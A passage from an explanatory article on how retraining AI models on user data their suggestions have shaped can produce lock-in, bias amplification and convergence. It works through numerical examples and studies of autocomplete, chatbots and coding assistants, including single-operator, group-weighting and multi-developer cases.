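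A strong enough preference for A among users prevents this. If more than about 63 per cent would write A unaided, the lower stable point disappears. With 55 per cent, it also disappears if the maximum influence falls from 2 to below about 1.49.

In principle, an operator could escape the lower point by deploying a neutral model once. A neutral model is above the tipping point, so retraining on the data it induces would lead towards A. But this assumes that users respond only to the current model. If their habits moved 2 per cent a day, as in the earlier example, the operator would have to keep the neutral model in place for about 104 days.

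The operator might also never suspect that a second stable point exists. Near the upper one, each update is 0.11 times as large as the one before, so Hardt's two-round calculation would give a feedback strength of 0.11 and imply that 87 per cent of users prefer A unaided, when the true figure is 55 per cent. A test with two nearly neutral versions would give a feedback strength close to 2.

### When preferences follow the model

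In this example, users' own leaning never changes, but Wei and colleagues analyse a loop in which users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. They describe each output *x* by a vector of features φ(*x*), such as tone or topic, scaled to length 1. They represent users' preferences as a vector *w* of weights on the same features. The appeal of an output, *r*(*x*), is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

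In each round, users choose among outputs of the current model, and the operator trains the next model on their choices, mixed with a share α of reference data. If users have very many outputs to choose from, the two updates are

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{v\,r_t(x)}}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,e^{v\,r_t(y)}},$$

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\kappa)\,w_t+\kappa\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}.$$

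Here *v* sets how strongly appeal determines users' choices, κ is how fast preferences change, and the last term is the average of the new model's features. The first equation adds reference data to the compounding described earlier for fixed preferences.

For two wordings with no features in common and no reference data, the equations reduce to two numbers, the model's log-odds *h* and users' preference for A over B, *d*:

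$$h_{t+1}=h_t+v\,d_t,\qquad d_{t+1}=(1-\kappa)\,d_t+\kappa\tanh(h_{t+1}/2).$$

Suppose users slightly prefer B, with *d* at −0.1, but the first model offers A 70 per cent of the time, and *v* is 1. If κ is 0.01, preferences hardly move, and B overtakes A after about ten rounds. If κ is 0.1, A's share first dips to 66 per cent, but by then users prefer A, and after 15 rounds the model offers it 96 per cent of the time. The outcome depends on whether the model learns users' preferences before its suggestions change them.

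Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, every output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' preferences match its features exactly. They also prove that, in this setting, an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over. But the proof requires a very large advantage. Even if the outputs share no features, the model must already produce the winning output more than 87.5 per cent of the time, and users' preferences must be close to its features. In the two-wordings example, A takes over from a much weaker position.

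With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. The theorem again requires far more reference data than necessary. If users chose almost at random, any positive share would be enough, but the theorem would still require more than five-sixths of the data to be reference data.

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator that initially produced ten classes of picture in roughly equal numbers. In each round, simulated users selected 5,000 of 10,000 generated images. Without reference data, when users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90 per cent reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

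These are single runs, though three repetitions with another type of generator gave consistent results. A more serious limitation is that κ was 0.01, so over 20 rounds preferences moved at most 18 per cent of the way towards the model's output. Fixed preferences would have produced much the same takeover. The main runs therefore show that users' initial preference can determine which convention wins, but they don't test whether a model's early output can change the preferences of users who favour another convention.

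The choice of reference data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep four classes above 8 per cent each while users preferred aeroplanes. A reference set with equal numbers of all ten classes failed even when it made up half of the training data, while one chosen to protect the four classes succeeded when it made up only a third. The second set used fewer images, but they assumed these were harder to collect, so the total cost was about 7 per cent higher.

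### Technologies that improve with adoption

Economists have also studied this kind of dependence on early events. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. New adopters arrive one at a time and choose whichever is better for them at that moment.

Puffert gives a numerical version in *Path Dependence*. Half of the adopters naturally prefer technology A, and at the start they value it at 10 and B at 8. The other half have the reverse values. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. If the two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, each technology has an even chance of winning. A head start of ten adoptions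 raises a technology's chance to about three in four.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) contrasts this with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. A lead then tends to shrink, so early accidents have no lasting effect.

In the tanh example, sampling error can have the same effect as these accidents. If the first model is exactly at the tipping point and each round supplies 1,000 texts, sampling error determines which way the loop goes. Once the loop has settled at −1.66, sampling error is very unlikely to move it past the tipping point, which is 1.45 away, because the typical error there is about 0.09.

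A programming language or library might become more useful because a model suggests it often, if AI tools work better with it, whereas a wording doesn't become more useful to the writer that way. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages and found much higher success rates in popular languages than in niche ones. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) finds that a model can also be considerably better at using one library than a competing one with similar functions.

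InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) describes how this advantage could sustain itself. Developers choose a technology because AI makes it easy to use, and their code then becomes training data that makes AI better at it. Its example is TypeScript, whose use on GitHub grew by 66 per cent in a year. But GitHub's *Octoverse* report notes that nearly every major framework for building web interfaces now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default, which could explain much of the growth without any loop. Gu and colleagues likewise say their results don't separate AI's effect from the advantages popular languages already had.

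### Have chatbot users become locked in?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find lock-in in a deployed AI system, and it concerns beliefs. It begins with a model in which people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and a language model's answers, while the language model learns from their estimates. People treat its answers as independent evidence, although these partly repeat what people said earlier, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

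Let *n* be the number of users, λ<sub>1</sub> the weight that the language model gives to each user's belief, and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight that each user gives to the model's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges to the truth if

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\le 1,$$

and almost certainly settles on a false value if the product is above 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. New measurements keep arriving, but repetition magnifies the early ones so much that later evidence can't correct their errors.

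They then simulated 100 people with a language model. Another copy of the model, playing an expert, summarized the group's opinions and reported them back as advice. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The instructions told each simulated person how much to trust the expert, so the result shows the possible effect of such trust but doesn't measure how much real users trust a chatbot.

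Qiu and colleagues examined 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT, collected over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages, and checked whether its trend changed suddenly when a new version of GPT arrived. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active individuals and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed to a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

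Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know what caused the drops. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. Lower variety also doesn't establish lock-in, which would require the change to persist when people encounter different suggestions or new evidence.

### Which libraries and styles do assistants prefer?

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. For new projects that needed high performance, they chose Python 58 per cent of the time and never chose Rust, which is usually better suited to such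 work.

These models are now old, and real projects provide more context than a short prompt. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) finds 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 code changes by AI agents. The changes covered several programming languages and many kinds of project, so this count isn't directly comparable with the test's, but it suggests that a narrow choice of libraries in a test doesn't have to carry over to everyday work.

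An assistant's most common choices can also change quickly. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares several generations of Claude models on the same requests, none of which named a tool. The most common choice changed in six of 19 categories between the earlier models and Fable 5. For caching, which stores results for reuse, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own code, while Fable 5 did so 57 per cent of the time. In other categories, the most common choice gained share, as with Stripe, which rose from 91 to 100 per cent of payment choices. Amplifying sells this kind of analysis to toolmakers, and some categories contain only about 20 choices.

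Changes in published code are closer to what a retraining loop would learn from. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines code linked to research papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case (words joined by underscores) rose from 40.7 per cent in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured 27 features of the names in public code on GitHub. The average difference between new Python projects fell by 19.7 per cent over the same period. They also compared projects whose change logs mention AI tools with projects whose logs don't:

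| Convention for function names | AI tools mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Python, snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust, snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| Java, camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| TypeScript, camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |

In each language, projects that mention AI tools use the already common convention more than other projects do. A feedback loop with a tipping point would produce this pattern, since it strengthens whichever convention is ahead. But so would a model that had learned each language's usual style, without any feedback. Developers who mention AI tools may also follow conventions more closely for other reasons.

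Groups still differ from one another. In five of the six languages studied, projects remain more similar if their owners are close in the network of people who work on the same code. An average for a whole language could therefore hide groups that have settled on different conventions.

There is no clear evidence yet that success in open-source software has shifted towards established developers either. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) analysed 908,000 contributors whose projects publish packages. After adjusting for longer careers, they estimated that generative AI had changed the weight of developers' persistent advantages by 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.23. That interval includes moderate changes in either direction. The study also concerns people's careers, so a few libraries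 could still have become more dominant.

In the two-wordings example, measuring an assistant's preferences gives *h* at one moment, but lock-in depends on the whole response curve. An operator could test for lock-in by giving similar groups of users different first models, retraining each model only on its own group's data, and checking whether the groups' conventions stay different. They could then give both groups the same neutral model and resume the separate retraining to see whether the difference lasts. None of these studies includes such an experiment.

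### A shared convention or a worse one?

Lock-in can be harmless. In his 1983 paper, Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. Chance determines which side wins, and no driver can then gain by switching alone. Everyone benefits from the agreement, and either side would have worked equally well. Similarly, if `get_user` and `fetch_user` are equally good names for a function, a model that leads all programmers to the same one may make their code easier to read.

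Arthur also gives an example of a worse outcome. One technology is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Another is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Everyone chooses the first, although the second would be worth more if each had more than 30 adoptions. At 90 adoptions, the second would be worth 31 and the first 19.

Puffert reports that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such mistakes would last if someone could foresee and correct them. The supplier of the better technology could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of case. In the first, the outcome makes no difference to efficiency. In the second, a better outcome was impossible to foresee or would cost too much to reach. In the third, people could profitably have corrected the outcome. They considered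 only the third kind a market failure, and they knew of no proven example.

Liebowitz and Margolis's best-known dispute was with the economic historian Paul David over the QWERTY keyboard. David had argued that QWERTY prevailed because early typing schools taught it, and that it then kept out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the evidence for Dvorak came from dubious experiments and that its advantage was at most 2 to 6 per cent, too little to justify retraining typists. Puffert notes that even if they were right, this wouldn't explain why QWERTY won in the first place.

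With autocomplete, too, a team has to weigh the benefit of a better convention against the effort of switching. Suppose that A and B are two functions for reading dates, and B takes three seconds longer per use because it causes more errors. B accounts for 84 per cent of uses at the lower stable point and 10 per cent at the upper one, so the lower point adds about 2.2 seconds per use. At the lower point, a team that reads dates 1,000 times a year in new code loses about 37 minutes a year. If converting its existing code took a working day, the team would need about 13 years to recover the time. If B also had a security flaw, switching could be worthwhile at once.

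An autocomplete operator could coordinate such a switch more easily than a typewriter manufacturer, because it can change every user's suggestions overnight. The operator would first have to know that A is better, which retraining alone doesn't show.

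## Whose behaviour decides where the loop settles?

Most of the examples so far assume that all users have the same leaning *s* and the same feedback strength *b*. Real users differ in both, but many share one model. Ordinary training weights each training example equally, so the users who supply the most have the most influence on what the model learns.

Suppose 30 per cent of users accept 60 per cent of the suggestions they see, the other 70 per cent accept 20 per cent, and everyone sees the same number of suggestions. Out of every 100 suggestions shown, the first group accepts 18 and the second accepts 14. If the operator trains on accepted suggestions, the first group supplies 56 per cent of the examples despite being 30 per cent of users.

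### A fixed point for two groups

Groups are easier to average with probabilities than with log-odds. In this section, *h* is therefore the amount by which the model's probability of A exceeds one half, so a model at 60 per cent has an *h* of 0.1. Users in group *g* write A with probability

$$\tfrac12+s_g+b_g\,h.$$

Let *w*<sub>g</sub> be the group's contribution weight, meaning its share of the training examples. Imitation fits the weighted average of the groups, which gives

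$$h_{t+1}=\sum_g w_g s_g+h_t\sum_g w_g b_g,\qquad h^*=\frac{\sum_g w_g s_g}{1-\sum_g w_g b_g}.$$

This is the earlier fixed point, *s*/(1 − *b*), with weighted averages in place of *s* and *b*. It assumes that acceptance rates stay constant and that a group's accepted examples contain A as often as the rest of its writing.

Suppose the majority, 70 per cent of users, has a leaning of +0.1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while the minority has a leaning of −0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.9. Without suggestions, 60 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority would write A, which is 51 per cent of all users. If each group is weighted by its share of users, *h*\* is 0.01/0.59, and the model gives A a probability of about 52 per cent. If each group is instead weighted by its share of accepted examples, *h*\* is −0.069/0.406, and the probability is about 33 per cent.

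As long as the loop converges, the weighted leanings determine which wording ends up more probable, and the feedback strengths determine by how much. Suggestible users can therefore amplify a preference they don't share. For example, if the minority had no leaning, weighting by people would give A a probability of 62 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if the minority were also no more suggestible than the majority.

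A group with extra weight doesn't necessarily benefit from it. When the model settles at 33 per cent, the minority writes A only 15 per cent of the time, half as often as it would without autocomplete.

The result also depends on how suggestions work. In the formula above, they add a push to a leaning that otherwise stays intact. But if the editor samples its suggestions and users switch to the suggested wording with probability κ, as in an earlier example, their own leaning counts only when they don't switch. The fixed point becomes

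$$h^*=\frac{\sum_g w_g(1-\kappa_g)\,s_g}{\sum_g w_g(1-\kappa_g)}.$$

When κ is 0.2 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, the model settles at 58 per cent if the weighting is by people and 56 per cent if it is by accepted examples. The minority now has little influence under either weighting, because it mostly contributes the model's own output.

### Do groups of users differ?

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on group differences. In it, 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short English texts, three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one requesting leave. The researchers randomly chose who in each country received inline suggestions from GPT-4o, and gave the model the same instructions for everyone.

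Indian participants accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19 per cent. The model wrote 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Indians made up 55 per cent of the participants who were given suggestions, but they would have supplied about 61 per cent of the accepted text.

Participants accepted 12 per cent of all suggestions shown, well below either group's average per task, so acceptance must have tended to be lower in tasks with more suggestions. People who keep typing instead of accepting a suggestion probably trigger more suggestions. An operator should therefore count each group's acceptances instead of assuming that everyone sees the same number of suggestions.

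With suggestions, Indian texts also became more similar to what Americans wrote unaided, by 0.22 standard deviations, while American texts became more similar to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Texts from the same country became more alike too, by a similar amount in India and the United States. When a classifier predicted the writer's country from the leave request, which mentions no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 per cent without suggestions to 60 per cent with them.

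The difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is small, and the results look more certain than they are because each text appears in many of the compared pairs. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians modified suggestions in significantly more tasks, 63.5 per cent compared with 59.4, but their significance test treats repeated resamples of the same data as new observations. The variation between resamples suggests that the difference could easily be due to chance.

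Familiarity with the language may explain part of the gap in acceptance. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six GPT-2 suggestions shown at a time. When suggestions appeared, non-native speakers accepted one 17 per cent of the time, and native speakers 12 per cent. The difference was not significant with only one suggestion, as in ghost text, but it grew with the number of suggestions.

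Even so, non-native speakers' emails contained an estimated 51 per cent more suggested words. Non-native speakers were also more likely to say they had used wording they would not have chosen themselves. These self-reports are weaker evidence of a change in writing than a comparison of texts would be.

The evidence on programmers covers who uses suggestions and how many they accept, but not how their code changes. In the Copilot data from Dohmke and colleagues, the least experienced fifth of developers accepted a larger share of suggestions than the most experienced fifth, so they would supply about 22 per cent more training examples for the same number of suggestions shown. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*) found that less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt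 Copilot.

Some novices' acceptances may be poor evidence of what they want. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research in which novices slowly accepted one suggestion after another, or followed suggestions that didn't match their intentions into long cycles of debugging. In a log of acceptances, these would count the same as an expert's considered choice.

Individuals can differ more than these broad groups do. Jiang and colleagues linked past acceptance to present acceptance using logs from only 113 developers, so a few enthusiasts could supply a large share of the accepted examples.

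Groups therefore differ in how much they accept and, at least in the Indian–American experiment, probably also in how suggestions change their writing. None of these studies estimates a separate *b* for each group, which would also require measuring the model's own leaning.

### When badly served users stop contributing

Contribution weights can also change as the loop runs. People who get poor suggestions may accept fewer of them, turn them off or move to a rival assistant. The next model then learns less from these people and may give those who remain even worse suggestions.

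Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) model this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They assume that a smaller share of a group stays each round as the group's loss rises, while a fixed number of new users joins. They show that a model can start out equally good for two groups of equal size and end up serving only one.

One of their examples translates easily to autocomplete. Half of users always write A, coded as 1, and half always write B, coded as −1. The model predicts a single number to minimize squared error, and the share of each group that stays is *e* to the power of minus that group's loss. When the prediction is 0, about 37 per cent of each group stays. But if chance leaves slightly more A users, the prediction moves towards 1, so fewer A users leave and more B users do. The imbalance grows by about 10 per cent a round at first, and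 eventually the model predicts A for everyone.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization as a remedy. Training minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, rather than the average loss. This gives more weight to examples that the model predicts badly, without needing to know which group a user belongs to. In an autocomplete task with crowdworkers, the method raised the minority's average satisfaction and slowed the growth of the disparity.

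The operator needs to set a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. If that group could be as small as 5 per cent of users, training has to guard against far more reweightings than if it is at least 30 per cent. The method also can't tell whether errors come from a badly served minority or from text that nobody could predict, such as random identifiers, so it may make the model less accurate for most users in order to fit noise.

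*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar loop with language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. "Self-consuming" means each model trains on its predecessor's output, and "performative" means the mix of prompts depends on how well that predecessor served each group. In most of the experiments, however, the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts falls on a fixed schedule, with no users reacting to the model. When the models continue news articles, for example, the share falls from 40 to 22 per cent over three generations.

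In the news task, right-leaning articles are the advantaged group, and an unbiased model would produce right-leaning continuations half the time. The share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56 to 71 per cent when each generation of Llama 3.1 continued training from the last, and to 65 per cent when each generation started again from the original model. It reached only 60 or 61 per cent when human-written text replaced the generated text, with the same falling share of prompts.

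These figures suggest that training on generated text matters more than losing the disadvantaged group. A comparison using Llama 2 supports this. The right-leaning share rose from 58 to 74 per cent when the disadvantaged group shrank, and to 75 per cent when the group's share stayed constant. The paper is inconsistent about which side starts with more articles, so it is unclear whether the models amplified an initial majority.

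In a second task, the models' preference for factual answers over creative writing also grew. In the third task, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems shrank, but overall accuracy also fell. A smaller gap between groups can therefore mean that the model has become worse for everyone.

The training objective also matters. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to prefer the better-written of two continuations, and the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63 to 61 per cent.

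Their remedy is to generate several answers to each prompt, score them for fluency and similarity to a human-written reference, and keep the best, generating more answers for the disadvantaged group. This reduced bias more than the alternatives in the news task, but keeping data from earlier generations worked better in the creative-writing task. The text that users finally wrote could serve as the reference for autocomplete. But the operator would have to know which group each user belongs to, and extra generated answers can't replace the preferences of people who have left.

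### What it costs to change the weights

An operator can change the contribution weights directly. The table applies four training rules to the earlier example. Here, 100 users each see 100 suggestions, and the suggestions add a push to users' leanings. The last column shows how many equally weighted, independent examples would be as informative as the training data.

| Training rule | Model's probability of A | Majority writes A | Minority writes A | Equivalent examples |
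|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Count every accepted example | 33% | 57% | 15% | 3,200 |
| Use at most 30 per user | 47% | 59% | 27% | 2,300 |
| Weight users equally | 52% | 60% | 32% | 2,500 |
| Train a model for each group | 62.5% and 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 1,400 and 1,800 |

Weighting users equally keeps both groups close to what they would write unaided, but loses about a fifth of the information. The loss grows steeply when usage is very uneven. If half of the 100 users accept one suggestion each and the other half accept 1,000 each, the 50,050 examples carry only about as much information as 200. The real loss is smaller, because choices by the same person are not independent. Equal weighting also gives someone who tried the editor once as much influence as someone who uses it all day, and lets anyone gain extra weight by creating many accounts.

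A cap on heavy users is simpler than reweighting and limits any one account's influence on the model. In the example, a cap of 20 would produce the same model as equal weighting but leave only 2,000 examples, so reweighting wastes less data. A cap can also discard rare material, since heavy users may be the only people who work with a particular library.

Training a separate model for each group gives the best fit but can distort the group's choices the most. If a model is given the user's group, Hardt's analysis of feedback that varies between contexts applies, and each group has its own fixed point, *s*<sub>g</sub>/(1 − *b*<sub>g</sub>). For the minority this is −0.2/0.1, or −2, which is below the lowest possible value of −0.5. The minority's model therefore stops offering A, although 30 per cent of the group would choose it unaided. With a shared model, the majority's examples prevent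 this.

Each separate model also has less training data, and the operator has to sort people into groups, perhaps by nationality or first language. A shared model can infer what a user wants from the text so far, but this may come too late. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o adapted once the text supplied an Indian context, but the first public figure it suggested to an Indian participant was never the one that participant finally wrote about.

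People who never accept a suggestion contribute no accepted examples, so reweighting those examples cannot represent them. To include them, the operator also has to train on text they type themselves, including text collected from people who have turned suggestions off and agree to share it.

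## What changes when several assistants train on the same corpus?

A developer can decide how much weight to give each of its users, but it can't control which other assistants they use. Someone might accept a phrase from an email program, repeat it in a code comment and publish the code, where a rival developer collects it as training data. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to such cases. The data that developer *i* collects now depend on every deployed model:

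$$z_i\sim\mathcal{D}_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n).$$

The developers may all see the same data, as when several navigation apps observe the same traffic, or different data, as when universities receive different applications from the same students.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

At a performatively stable equilibrium, each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together induce, so retraining changes none of them. At a Nash equilibrium, each developer also accounts for its own model's effect on the data, while treating the other models as fixed. With only one developer, the first reduces to a performatively stable model and the second to the performative optimum.

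The earlier coin example shows the difference. Suppose that two models now share its feedback of 0.2, contributing 0.1 each.

| Outcome | θ of each model | Predicted share writing A in comments | Actual share | Squared loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable equilibrium | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.286 | 78.6% | 75.7% | 0.1847 |
| Lowest total loss | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

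At the Nash equilibrium, both developers exaggerate the likelier wording, but less than a single developer with the same total influence would. This is because each ignores the benefit to its rival when users become more predictable. Narang and colleagues don't establish how the two equilibria compare in general with the best outcome for all developers combined.

### When influences add up

Suppose the same people use an assistant in their code editor and another in their email program, and both developers train on everything these people write. If the influences add, users write A with log-odds

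$$0.2+0.6\,h_{\text{editor}}+0.6\,h_{\text{email}}.$$

Either assistant alone would settle at log-odds of 0.5, where 62 per cent of users write A. When both are in use, the models become identical after one round because they have fitted the same text. The feedback strength is then 1.2, which produces the runaway loop described earlier.

Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium if the developers' ratios εβ/γ are small enough in combination:

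$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2}<1.$$

Here ε<sub>i</sub> limits how far developer *i*'s data can move when any model changes, including a rival's. Under squared error, where β equals γ, a developer that entered 0.6 for each assistant would get 0.85 from the formula and think the loop was safe. But when both models move together, the data move by 0.6√2 per unit of distance between the old and new pairs of models. Each ε<sub>i</sub> is therefore about 0.85, and the formula gives 1.2. The mixture guarantee in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* does not depend on this condition.

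An A/B test can mislead a developer in the same way. If the editor's developer compares two versions of its model while the email model stays fixed, it correctly measures a strength of 0.6, but the whole loop has a different strength.

A developer can be just as misled by watching its own loop settle. Suppose the editor's model retrains daily and the email model once a year, both starting at 0. The editor's model settles within weeks, with 62 per cent of users writing A. It settles again at 78 per cent after the email model's next update, and at 91 per cent a year later. The editor's developer sees a stable loop almost all the time, although the two loops together are unstable and keep pushing the share of A up.

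If each person uses only one of the assistants, the combined strength stays at 0.6 even when both developers train on the pooled text, because each writer responds to only one model. If the strengths differ, the combined strength is their average, weighted by how much text each assistant's users supply. This average is exact if the strengths are measured in probabilities, as for groups within one product. Pooling can therefore stabilize a retraining loop that would be unstable on its own. For example, strengths of 1.2 and 0.4 average 0.8 if both groups write the same amount.

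Most real cases probably lie in between. If two assistants each have a strength of 0.6, again measured in probabilities, their combined strength reaches 1 when two-thirds of the text comes from people who use both. This assumes that the influences add in full, but a second suggestion of the same phrase may have less effect than the first. The writing experiments described earlier gave each participant at most one assistant, so they didn't test this.

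### Can retraining become chaotic?

When users follow suggestions too strongly, the retraining loop drifts to an extreme. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining can become chaotic when several developers predict the same outcome and each prediction pushes that outcome in the opposite direction.

The developers don't refit their models completely. Each round, they use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies every weight in the model by a factor that depends on its error, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With two features and identical models, a single number *p*, the weight on one feature, describes the whole system. In the paper's simulation, it follows

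$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-20\,\eta\,(1+L)\,(p_t-0.7),$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The stable value of *p* is 0.7. But when *L* is 14 and η is 0.05, each correction overshoots. Starting from 0.2, *p* goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and so on without settling.

"Chaos" here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of the resulting sequences come arbitrarily close together again and again, but also keep separating. The proof requires that all developers use the same fixed learning rate and that their total influence exceed a threshold that depends on that rate. Many weak developers together, or one powerful developer alone, can exceed the threshold.

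Smaller updates prevent the chaos. In the simulation, *p* returns to 0.7 after a small disturbance if η is below about 0.032. Full retraining with the same influence would be unstable, but *p* would alternate predictably between 0 and 1.

Chaos of this kind is unlikely in autocomplete, where users mostly move towards the model. An influence of 14 would mean users moved fourteen times as far as the models, in the opposite direction. Even people who avoid phrases they associate with AI probably don't react that strongly.

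### Public text and private logs

Assistants can influence each other through their training data even if they have no users in common. Anyone can collect public code and web pages, which contain accepted suggestions from every assistant. But acceptance logs mostly stay with the company that recorded them or its affiliates, as they do under GitHub's policy.

Unlike an assistant's own log, public text omits rejected suggestions and usually doesn't show which assistant wrote what. Cursor can learn from its log within two hours, but a rival can learn from the same code only after someone publishes it and the rival trains on a newly collected corpus.

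Models become more alike when they train on public text, but can diverge when each trains on its own private logs. Suppose two assistants have the same number of users, with no overlap. Without suggestions, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would write A. The feedback strength, again measured in probabilities, is 0.6 for both.

| Training data | Models' probabilities of A | Users who write A |
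|---|---:|---:|
| Private logs only | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |
| Half private, half public | 57% and 43% | 64% and 36% |
| Public text only | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |

Training on private logs widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 50. If the assistants train only on public text, the models become identical and the gap between the groups of users stays at 20 points.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites studies in which different families of language models produced increasingly similar output, and others in which models made their users' writing more alike. It suggests that the two effects may reinforce each other. But models could also become similar because developers start from the same older web pages or use the same training methods. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) says that much more research is needed to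 separate the effect of shared generated data from other causes. It also finds that a model can benefit from training on another's output by learning concepts that its own training data lacked.

### When a rival's output enters the training data

Ferbach and colleagues proved that training on the outputs users choose raises the average reward in a single loop with fixed preferences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. Their models learn from a mixture of real data, generated data, and user-selected generated data. The pair converges to a single stable point if the losses are strongly convex, the models respond smoothly, and enough of the data is real. But selecting more data for one model can make that model worse at the stable point.

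Suppose an assistant's users select completions that are more often correct but have fewer comments. Training on these completions raises the model's correctness by 1 point and lowers its use of comments by 1 point. A rival trains on the resulting code, and its correctness falls by 1.5 points because it relies on comments to interpret code. If the rival's errors enter the first assistant's next training set and lower its correctness by the same 1.5 points, the first assistant ends up 0.5 points less correct than it would have been without the selection.

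Zhang and colleagues give an example with a text model and an image model in which the net effect is also −0.5. However, retraining would never reach the stable point, because part of the error reverses sign and grows by 64 per cent with each pass through both models.

Their experiment with image generators is better evidence, because there the models did nearly stop changing. One model's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool colours. At first, half of each model's training images were real and half were generated images that users had selected. The researchers then raised the warm model's share of selected images to 60 per cent. Its reward rose in the settings where at most 30 per cent of the generated images it trained on came from the cool model, but fell in one setting where the cool model supplied more.

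Another experiment used two small language models, one that summarized long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on the other's kind of text. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but their behaviour on the other model's inputs changed more. An autocomplete developer that tests only on Python might similarly miss a rival's influence on its suggestions for Java.

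The language-model test did not show selection backfiring, so the evidence that it can backfire comes from images and constructed examples. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests with deliberately conflicting preferences. Real users of two code assistants probably agree with each other much more than that, at least about whether code works.

### When users choose between models

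Private feedback can also separate models that start out identical. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of language models on simulated feedback derived from American opinion surveys. The simulated users were 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly.

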